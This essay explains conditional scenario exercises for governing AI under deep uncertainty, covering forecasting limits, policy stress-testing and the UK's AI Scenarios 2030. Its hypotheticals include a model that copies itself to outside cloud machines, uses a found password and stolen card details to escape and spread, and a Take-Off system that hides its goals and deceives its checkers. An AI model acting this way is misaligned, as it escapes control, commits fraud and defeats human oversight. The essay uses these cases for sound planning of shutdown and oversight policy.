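# Conditional scenario exercises for governing AI under deep uncertainty

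## What a conditional scenario exercise is

A conditional scenario exercise is a structured session or analysis in which people assume that certain events have happened, then work out what would follow and how they should respond. Governments, research institutes and AI companies use these exercises to test their policies against developments that nobody can forecast with confidence. In a typical exercise, people might assume that an unreleased AI model has copied itself to rented computers at a cloud provider, then determine who would find out, who would be responsible for dealing with it, and who would have the authority to order a shutdown.

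People can work out what problems this scenario would raise without knowing whether it has one chance in ten of happening next year or one in ten thousand. The company that trained the model may notice a large outbound transfer of data, while the cloud provider sees only a new customer with a valid payment method. Unless someone has arranged for the two to talk, neither will know what the other has seen. Inside the company, the security team, the researchers who trained the model and the lawyers could each reasonably assume another group is in charge. The head of security can switch off the company's own machines but has no authority over the provider's. The provider would have to act under its contract terms or on a government's order, and in some countries it may be unclear which official could give that order.

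Real exercises produce similar findings. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which four groups played senior US security officials responding to a massive cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack, and they recognized that the United States had no worked-out plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the compromised systems. Both problems exist today, regardless of how likely such an attack is.

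Probability matters again when participants decide which precautions to pay for. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and would avert a loss *L* if the event occurred. On a simple expected-cost calculation, it is worth buying when the probability *p* of the event exceeds *c*/*L*. Suppose also that the loss is $100 million and participants' estimates of *p* range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. An agreed contact list that costs $10,000 to set up and maintain has a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which is below everyone's estimate, so they can all support it without settling their disagreement. A $5 million isolation system has a threshold of 1 in 20, which falls within the range of their estimates, so whether it is worth buying depends on whose estimate is right. An exercise is therefore better for discovering what is missing than for deciding how much to spend on expensive remedies.

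### Deep uncertainty, forecasts and scenarios

The parties to a decision face deep uncertainty when they do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on planning under these conditions, adds disagreement over how to value the outcomes. AI policy involves all three problems. It is unclear whether a duty to report accidents would make companies more careful or more secretive. Estimates of when AI systems will acquire a given ability differ widely. People who agreed on both points could still disagree about how much to delay useful technology for a given reduction in risk.

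Most everyday uncertainty is shallower than this. Marchau and colleagues grade uncertainty by how much a planner can say about the future. Mail delivery is predictable enough from past experience. A shopper choosing a supermarket line can weigh probabilities. Someone who keeps an umbrella in the car has a few plausible futures in mind but hasn't assigned them probabilities. Uncertainty becomes deep when there are a great many plausible futures, or when planners know only that they don't know what might happen.

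A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how likely it is. A scenario is a description of events that could happen, which people use to test a decision. Presenting a scenario does not imply that it is likely. If no model copies itself to outside computers next year, a forecast that one would do so was wrong, but a scenario about it is no less useful. A scenario is bad if its events are implausible or leave the participants with nothing to decide.

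A conditional exercise still involves prediction, because participants suspend judgment only on the premise. Once they accept that the model is loose, they might predict that the provider would need two days to suspend the account, or that the government would hear of the incident from the press. These conditional predictions can be wrong, so an exercise can mislead its participants even if the premise later comes true in every detail.

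### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Many practitioners use the word "scenario" more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, and normative scenarios describe how to reach a set target. For the self-copying model, a predictive study would estimate the year models become able to copy themselves. An exploratory study would trace different ways the first week might go. A normative study might start from a goal, such as every large cloud provider being able to cut off a runaway model within an hour, and work backward to the contracts, staff and laws that the goal requires.

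Conditional exercises mostly rely on exploratory scenarios. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) consider these the most suitable type for assessing the effects of AI, because they start from the present and give people a basis for developing and judging policies. For their study, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote short stories about harm from generative AI in the news five years in the future. Kieslich and his colleagues then sorted the stories by the harms and remedies in them, which produced a map of concerns but no estimate of how often any of them would materialize.

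The finer version of the typology in FoAM's *scenario methods* classes "what if" scenarios as predictive, along with forecasts, even though most people would describe a conditional exercise as a "what if". The classification makes more sense given that people can leave the premise entirely open and still try to predict what would follow from it.

A single document can also be both predictive and exploratory. *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative of AI development published in 2025, is partly predictive because its authors then considered 2027 the most likely year for the developments it describes, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The exploratory part is a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. A ministry that thinks the dates are far too early or too late can still work through the events in order and ask what it would do at each one.

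### Two ways of planning

In the older way of planning, called "predict, then act", planners settle on a best estimate of the future, or a set of probabilities, and choose the policy that does best under it. In their recorded course *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty (DMDU)*, Lempert and Miro accept that this works well when uncertainties are small.

Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, gives a good example from New York in the early 1970s. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, used alarms from 1967 to 1969 to predict what share of the alarms from each street alarm box in the Bronx would be for structural fires. They predicted under half of one percent for one box and almost 32 percent for another about three blocks away on the same street. The two boxes had about the same number of alarms in 1970, but the first had no structural fires and the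 second had 25. The fire department adopted a policy of sending fewer units to boxes like the first, which kept crews free for boxes like the second. Walker points out that this depended on the pattern of alarms staying steady from year to year.

Predict-then-act, which one of Walker's colleagues calls "plan and pray", can fail when conditions change. Marchau and colleagues report that most passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry companies' price response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the predicted number of passengers. AI policy looks more like the tunnel than the alarm boxes, since companies, governments and criminals all change their behavior in response to one another and to the policy itself.

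RAND, on its page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, also blames the approach for overconfidence among experts and distrust among the public. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) likewise argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. This could happen in an argument over AI. If the case for a safety rule rests on a predicted date for some dangerous capability, opponents can attack the date and never discuss the rule. When the date passes without incident, the rule loses its support whether or not it was sensible.

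The alternative is to prepare, monitor and adapt, which means taking some first steps now, watching how events develop, and changing course as planners learn more. Much of the work is deciding in advance what to watch for and how to respond. For example, a company might sign an emergency agreement with its cloud providers today. It might also choose a signpost, which is an observable event or measurement that shows an assumption behind the plan is failing. One signpost would be a test in which a model manages to copy itself to an outside machine. The company could then make an if-then commitment, promising to restrict its models' network access if the signpost appears.

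This way of planning has drawbacks. Monitoring takes staff and money, and a plan that can change gives less certainty to those who must live under it. It also works only if the response is faster than the change. Marchau and colleagues therefore set the trigger for a new policy before the old one stops working, leaving more time than the switch takes. If a law needs two years to pass and a capability goes from first warning to widespread use in six months, a law drafted only after the warning will come at least 18 months too late. To respond in time, someone would need to hold the necessary powers beforehand.

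### Stress-testing a policy

Conditional exercises fit this second way of planning because they let people stress-test a policy, which means holding it fixed, varying the circumstances, and looking for those in which it fails. Engineers do the same to structures, and financial regulators to banks. Participants start with a policy, so unlike in predict-then-act, they do not have to agree on a likely future first.

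Suppose a company has a rule that the head of security may shut down any model. The rule works if a model misbehaves inside the company's own data center. It fails if the model is running on a provider's machines, for the reason already given, or if the head of security is on a long flight and has no deputy. The company can then amend the rule by naming a deputy and writing a shutdown clause into its cloud contracts, and test the new version in the same situations and some harder ones. It hopes to end up with a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many different scenarios even if it is the best in none.

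Passing such a test is much less informative than failing it. Walker lists several weaknesses of working with a limited set of scenarios. Experts usually choose which outside forces to include, although no one can make that judgment under real uncertainty. Nor can anyone tell whether the chosen scenarios cover nearly all possible futures or only a small part of them. And if a policy's results differ greatly between scenarios, policymakers may conclude that they know too little to decide and do nothing, which Walker considers probably the worst outcome. For the same reasons, Marchau and colleagues consider a handful of scenarios suited to the umbrella kind of uncertainty and look to broader methods for the deep kind. The missing deputy, however, is a real defect even if that exact scenario never occurs. It seems right to use small exercises to find faults and to be skeptical when anyone cites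 one as proof that a policy is sound.

### Where the method comes from

The method dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst working for the US military, began to describe possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. He called the stories "scenarios" and did not use the word for predictions. Börjeson and colleagues do count predictive studies as scenarios, but concede that Kahn and a later co-author, Anthony Wiener, would have rejected that usage.

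Businesses took up the idea in the early 1970s. Pierre Wack began developing scenarios to guide strategy at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971. He wanted to change how managers saw the outside world before they settled on a course. The 1973 oil shock then caught much of the industry unprepared and exposed the weakness of forecasts that projected a single future, and many other large firms adopted the technique. The evidence for its value in business is still largely anecdotal, and much of it comes from Shell.

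RAND's "Day After" exercises of the early 1990s are the closest predecessor of today's AI exercises. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, ran four series of them for the US Air Force, with more than 200 participants from government agencies, Congress, the military, the press and policy research organizations. Each series began with a different nuclear crisis: a loss of central control over the Soviet arsenal, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on South Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. The study addressed conditional questions, such as how the United States should respond if a new nuclear power used its weapons against US forces or allies.

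In 1990 the United States answered Iraq's invasion of Kuwait with Desert Shield, a large build-up of troops and aircraft at bases in the region. Most participants judged that plans on this model would be seriously deficient against an enemy with even a small nuclear arsenal that could survive attack. In effect, they stress-tested the plans without estimating how likely such an enemy was. The result was still a matter of opinion. Millot and colleagues meant to survey the thinking of Washington's policy community, and their exercises could not show how a real adversary would behave.

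From the 2000s, a group of researchers, many of them at RAND and at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, turned these habits into a field called "decision-making under deep uncertainty". Their main addition was computing power. Kahn or Wack could write a few stories by hand, but an analyst with a simulation model can test a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions and then look for what the failures have in common. Many of the early applications were in water management and climate policy.

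### The three forms in use for AI

People who work on AI policy use the method in three main forms. In a tabletop exercise, participants take turns talking through their decisions, usually in assigned roles and led by a facilitator. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND's center for the geopolitics of advanced AI has run hundreds of these simulations. In the written form, an analyst applies one policy to a detailed scenario step by step, checking at each point what the policy would require and whether it would help. In the comparative form, analysts test many policies against many scenarios, often by computer, and look for policies that perform acceptably in most of the scenarios.

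The forms also inform one another. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and a policy analyst can use the finished narrative to test a proposal that none of the players in those exercises had seen.

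## When to use an exercise instead of a forecast

Whether to run an exercise depends partly on how good the available forecasts are and partly on whether the decision needs a date at all. A government that knew the year in which AI would overtake human researchers would have little use for scenarios, because it could schedule its laws, hiring and spending by counting backward from that date.

### How the forecasts have moved

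Katja Grace and colleagues run large surveys that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. The median estimate of the year by which this has a 50% chance of happening was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, compares this 13-year shift with the answers on "full automation of labor". That median also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but was still 69 years later than the first. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both medians could be good estimates.

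Other forecasts have moved further. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his colleagues have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an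 "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that this system would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

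The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from its own models. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone must be speeding up progress about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model. Outsiders cannot check the new estimate properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

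METR also measures models' time horizons, which many forecasters extrapolate. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The rate matters a lot for planning because, starting from 27 hours, models would reach a month of human work, about 160 hours, in roughly nine months at the newer rate and 18 months at the older one.

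These measurements are imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. The same month, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In mid-January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the newest model was estimated at about 12 hours, and the prediction already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). November's figure of 27 hours is close to the prediction, but it comes from harder tasks, so it is unclear how good the prediction was.

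Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 23 percent of its own research tasks in March and 46 percent in October, counting tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is fairly fast improvement, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that the well-known extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's figures and METR's could both be right, because METR's tasks have checkable answers and much of a researcher's work does not.

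### Why accuracy is hard to check

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. A good record on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to AGI. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, points to a tournament on existential risks that brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed widely about the risk from AI. Grace and colleagues warn that their own respondents' answers vary too much for most of them to be close to the truth.

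Checking progress along the way is difficult because the usual tests become less informative as models improve. One standard exam for language models covers 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. So many models then scored in the high 80s that it was hard to distinguish them by their results. Some of the exam's questions may also have leaked into training data. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 could fill it in correctly 57 percent of the time.

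Forecasters also differ in what they are predicting. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to show broad productivity gains from electricity, although software spreads much faster.

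Forecasts can also change what happens. An optimistic one attracts money and talent, which may bring the predicted event forward, while a frightening one may lead to rules that delay it. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in the same post that predicts a superhuman researcher in 2027. If companies paused and no such researcher appeared that year, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the warning had worked.

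Sarma and colleagues still consider some signals much sturdier than others:

| Signal | Robustness | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Physical resources available for training | Computing power is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Industry's belief in near-term progress | Markets can be irrational |
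| Shift toward earlier dates | High | Direction of movement across surveys, markets and models | Definitions vary and the pools of forecasters are biased |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Whether more computing power and data still improve models predictably | The pattern may break if methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Point estimates from various methods | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
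| Economic impact forecasts | Low | Projected effects on output and jobs | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The ratings reflect how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. They are also one team's judgment, and the team used language models to draft most of its text, then checked and revised it. Still, the overall pattern seems right. Planners can put some weight on the direction of the forecasts but very little on any particular year.

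### The case for forecasting

Some things about AI are quite predictable. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and data centers take so long to order and build that much of next year's capacity is already visible. Forecasters also do well on short-range questions with clear answers. Metaculus is well calibrated on them overall, meaning that events its users rate at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

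Forecasters' record on AI is weaker. Convergence Analysis cites a study in which Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though a study of a different set of AI questions found better results. But people can learn to forecast AI progress better. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in forecasting benchmark scores in which AI researchers underestimated progress at first but were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to guess too low.

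Forecasters can also argue that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. The $5 million isolation system discussed earlier is worth buying if the chance of a $100 million loss is above 1 in 20, so a company that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower. An unstated estimate is worse than a stated one because nobody can challenge it, compare it with other estimates or check it afterward.

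The same goes for choosing scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 uncertain features of the future, with 47 possible values between them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, which the researchers cut to four using expert forecasts. An organizer who picks four scenarios by hand makes the same kind of cut without showing how. If one policy does better in some scenarios and a rival does better in the others, someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely. Convergence Analysis concedes this, even though it wants more scenario planning.

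This objection is strong, and it shows that scenarios don't remove the need for probability. But some decisions, such as whether to set up the cheap contact list, need only a very rough forecast. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, which doesn't require exact probabilities. Organizers can answer much of the objection by recording a rough range of likelihood for each scenario and their reasons for leaving others out. This may also help participants avoid overestimating how likely an event is because its story is vivid.

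### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast falls between a forecast and an exercise. It gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens, such as the probability of a serious accident in the following year if a country requires AI companies to report accidents. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because an official who hears only that some disaster has a 20 percent chance doesn't learn whether a proposed law would change that probability.

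It is tempting to ask for the chance of an accident with the law and without it, and to treat the difference as the effect of the law. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting, since the policymaker wants to know what the law would cause. A made-up example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose three years in ten are dangerous and the rest are calm. In a dangerous year the chance of a serious accident is 40 percent without the law and 30 percent with it. In a calm year it is 4 percent without and 3 percent with. The law therefore cuts the risk by a quarter in either kind of year. But legislators act when they are frightened, so they pass the law in 80 percent of dangerous years and 10 percent of calm ones. The correct conditional forecasts are then

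P(accident | law) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.03) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 24%

P(accident | no law) = (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.04) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

Someone who compared the two would conclude that the law more than triples the risk. One remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that the law passes or fails for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a coin toss in the legislature.

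Conditional forecasts also have practical problems. Only one branch happens, so nobody can score the forecasts for the other. Prediction markets must refund every bet if the condition fails, and conditional questions attract few customers. AI systems can answer these questions immediately, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested some about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers in the field told Astral Codex Ten that the systems were probably still behind the top human forecasters.

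Exercises and conditional forecasts work well together because an exercise can reveal questions that forecasters might never have thought to ask. For example, participants in the exercise about the self-copying model may find that the outcome depends on whether the cloud provider would suspend an account within a day of a phone call from the developer. That question is narrow enough that forecasters who know the provider could give a useful probability.

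### Choosing a tool for each policy

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing, and a planner can turn their scheme into two questions. The first is whether the policy would be worth adopting under both the earliest and the latest arrival dates for advanced AI that serious advisers defend. If so, the planner can stop arguing about dates and run an exercise to improve the policy. If not, the second question is whether a visible warning would come early enough to act on. If it would, the planner can prepare the policy and wait for the warning. Otherwise, the decision depends on timing, and the planner needs a forecast despite its weaknesses.

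An exercise can help more than a forecast when a policy would be useful on any timeline. Suppose a government is considering a team to test AI models before their release. The team would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027, in 2047 or through some method that nobody has invented yet, so a better forecast would not change the decision to create it. A tabletop exercise is a good way to find out whether the team is badly designed. Participants might assume that a company calls on a Friday evening to report that an unreleased model can break into power plants. They would soon discover whether the team has a legal right to examine the model, a computer secure enough to hold it, and anyone on duty before Monday. Timing does affect how big the team should be. A staff of 50 may be sensible on any timeline, but a staff of 5,000 would take money and engineers from other work and be much harder to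 justify if AGI were decades away.

Whether a policy is worth its cost can depend on when dangerous models appear. Suppose the government is considering heavily guarded data centers to stop foreign spies from stealing such models. The data centers would cost $200 million a year from the day work starts and take two years to become secure. The theft of a dangerous model would cost $2 billion, and spies would steal the first one soon after it appeared if it were unprotected. The government can start now or in three years. Starting now costs an extra $600 million and prevents a theft only if the first dangerous model appears between years two and five, because neither plan is ready before then and both are ready afterward. Starting now is therefore worth the money only if the chance of the model appearing in that period is above 600/2,000, or 30 percent.

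This is a much better question for forecasters than "When will AGI arrive?" Someone who expects dangerous models in the 2040s would probably put the chance well below 30 percent and prefer to wait. Someone who is 75 percent sure that they will arrive next year should also reject the early start, because that leaves at most a 25 percent chance that they will arrive during the window. That person should want protection that can be ready within months. If the forecasts fall on both sides of 30 percent, the government could pay for site selection and engineering plans now, which would shorten the wait later at a fraction of the cost. It could then run an exercise with an early arrival date and a late one to check that the plan has a fallback. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the November forecasts, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.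 It warns equally against plans that would not be ready for an arrival in 2027 and plans that fail if AI takes longer.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared is worse than preparing too early. They recognize that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of spending. Calculating the break-even probability limits how much spending it can justify.

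Some policies can wait for a signal, such as extra unemployment pay for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The government does not need to predict the year, because job losses will show up in the statistics. It does need to pass the law, set aside the money and build the payment system beforehand, which Sarma and colleagues expect to take years. Suppose payments begin once unemployment in the most exposed occupations has risen by two percentage points over two quarters, and the figures take two months to come out. Workers who lose their jobs at the start would wait at least eight months for help. If most of them have savings for only three months, the government needs a faster indicator, such as weekly benefit claims. Monitoring is the main tool for this kind of policy. Short-range forecasts of unemployment could add some warning, and a tabletop exercise could test who certifies the figures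 and whether the payment system can handle a surge.

Even this policy could become urgent. Sarma and colleagues recognize that if AI automated a broad range of office work at once, people could lose their jobs faster than retraining and job changes could help them. The planner would then need a forecast of how likely that is. More generally, the sorting goes out of date as AI progress speeds up. During a response that takes seven months, METR's time horizon would double once at the rate reported in March 2025, but nearly twice at the November 2026 rate.

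## Writing the set of scenarios

An organizer should start by writing down the decision the exercise will test, because that decision determines which differences between futures matter. "Should one official have the power to order a cloud provider to shut down a runaway AI model?" is narrow enough to test, because participants can work out whether the power would have helped in each scenario. "How should the government respond to advanced AI?" is too broad, since no session could show that an answer to it had failed.

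Next, the organizer lists the uncertainties that could change the decision. For the shutdown power, these might include where the model is running, how soon its developer notices that it has escaped, and who else depends on the same machines. The organizer can leave out the price of AI subscriptions, because it wouldn't affect how useful the power is. The organizer should also leave out anything the government controls. For example, whether the government hires enough staff to use the power is part of the policy, so participants should be free to change it.

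A broader decision involves a longer list of uncertainties. The UK Government Office for Science wanted scenarios that any department could use. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team used desk research and expert workshops to identify 27 uncertainties, then grouped them into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. To qualify, a factor had to be both important and highly uncertain. The team included nearly certain developments, such as further improvement in frontier models over the next few years, in every scenario.

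### Sampling by combination

Authors who go straight from the list to the stories tend to write about whatever worries them most at the time. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government drew up 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide its emergency planning. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were a flu pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Each of the 12 may have been worth planning for, but the set was a poor basis for comparing policies, because the results would have reflected its authors' concerns more than the country's risks. A measure that worked only against terrorists could have passed in 80 percent of the scenarios, and one that worked only against natural hazards in at most 20 percent.

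Sampling by combination guards against this. The author turns each chosen uncertainty into a question with a few fixed answers, then builds scenarios from the combinations of answers. For the shutdown power, three yes-or-no questions give eight scenarios:

| Scenario | Is the model on foreign machines? | Does the developer notice late? | Do hospitals use the same machines? | What happens to the order |
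|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | It works |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | The official must first find other computers for the hospitals |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | The provider obeys, but copies are already running elsewhere |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Hospitals lose service, and copies survive elsewhere |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | The provider may ignore it |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | A foreign official must decide whether to cut off the hospitals |
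| 7 | Yes | Yes | No | The provider may ignore it, and copies have spread |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three problems arise at once |

The order works as intended in one of the eight scenarios. The combinations are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean the order has a one-in-eight chance of working. The table is useful because each problem occurs in half of the scenarios, both with and without each of the others. Someone writing four stories from imagination might have the developer raise the alarm at the start of every one, since that is a natural way to open a story. The participants would then never have to deal with late discovery.

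The main drawback is time, since eight scenarios at half a day each take four days. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of scenarios, so five questions give 32 scenarios and take 16 days. An organizer can halve the work by running only scenarios 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each problem still appears in two of the four, and the four still cover every combination of answers to any two questions. Scenarios 1, 4, 6 and 7 are balanced in the same way but are a worse choice. In those four, hospitals use the machines only when the order is already in trouble for another reason, so participants could easily miss that the official has no plan for the hospitals.

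The method also leaves out any question that nobody thought to ask. All eight scenarios assume that the order is genuine, so the table would not reveal whether a criminal could forge one to shut down a competitor's machines. Still, the method works well enough for small sets, and a 2026 pilot in capability planning, described in a later section, samples its scenarios this way.

Authors have to remove combinations that make no sense. The GO-Science team gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It checked every outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting. This is a practical way to get a usable set, but both the elimination and the vote can reintroduce bias. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the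 Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. That tendency is another reason for authors to record why they left scenarios out.

### From a combination to a story

A combination is only a list of conditions, and participants need to know how those conditions came about. For scenario 3, the author might write that a model finds a password for an outside cloud account in a customer's files. It copies itself there because its session is about to end before it has finished its task. The developer's monitoring software flags the transfer, but an analyst closes the alert. The copies use stolen card details to rent more machines, and nine days later a bank traces the fraud to the cloud provider.

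Each link in this chain gives participants something to change. They could keep passwords out of customer files, require a second person to review large transfers, or make the provider check new customers more carefully. They would have much less to change if they knew only that the developer discovered the escape after nine days.

The author should then ask, for each actor in the story, why it would act as described. The analyst might close the alert because the last 200 were false alarms. The provider might leave the account open because the customer is paying and nobody has complained. If an actor goes against its own interests just to keep the plot going, the author should supply a reason or change the plot. Otherwise participants may spend the session arguing about whether the story is plausible.

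In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota wanted a story in which two or more companies or countries have artificial superintelligence (ASI) at the same time. ASI means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. They had to explain why the leader wouldn't use its ASI to destroy the others' projects. In their story, nobody attacks because nobody is sure enough of their lead, or safe enough from a counterattack, to take the risk. The rivals stayed close because several had the necessary energy, computing power, data and talent, and well-resourced competitors could steal the crucial designs.

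### How the UK government built AI Scenarios 2030

The team wrote the first British set quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, dated it January 2024 and did not publish it until April 2025. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026. For the new set, the office worked with the science and technology ministry and with the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen government departments and bodies, from the Treasury to the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops. Sixteen outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Diane Coyle, reviewed drafts or gave advice.

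The authors rewrote the evidence but kept the earlier uncertainties largely as they were. The biggest change was to separate the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it, which made six uncertainties. They then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
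| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover the range of outcomes the authors consider plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI is much better than it was in 2026. A high score isn't always good, since a 5 for job displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

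The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. In the first, progress slows after 2028, and AI writes nearly all software but still struggles with open-ended work. Slow Burn adds a fall in AI share prices, public opposition and legal worries, so businesses give AI little freedom and job losses are mostly confined to junior roles. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best private ones. Businesses and criminals can both adapt these models cheaply, and criminals use them to automate cyberattacks lasting weeks.

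In the second trajectory, progress continues until AI can do most of the work that a person could do remotely. In the Augmented Growth scenario, serious accidents have pushed governments to agree on safety standards. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In the Transformation Economy scenario, two US companies dominate the market, and most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

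Take-Off is the only scenario in the third trajectory. Starting in 2029, AI that automates AI research improves itself until it outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. The United States, in a race with China, gives its leading system control over critical infrastructure. The system has acquired hidden goals during training and deceives the people who check it.

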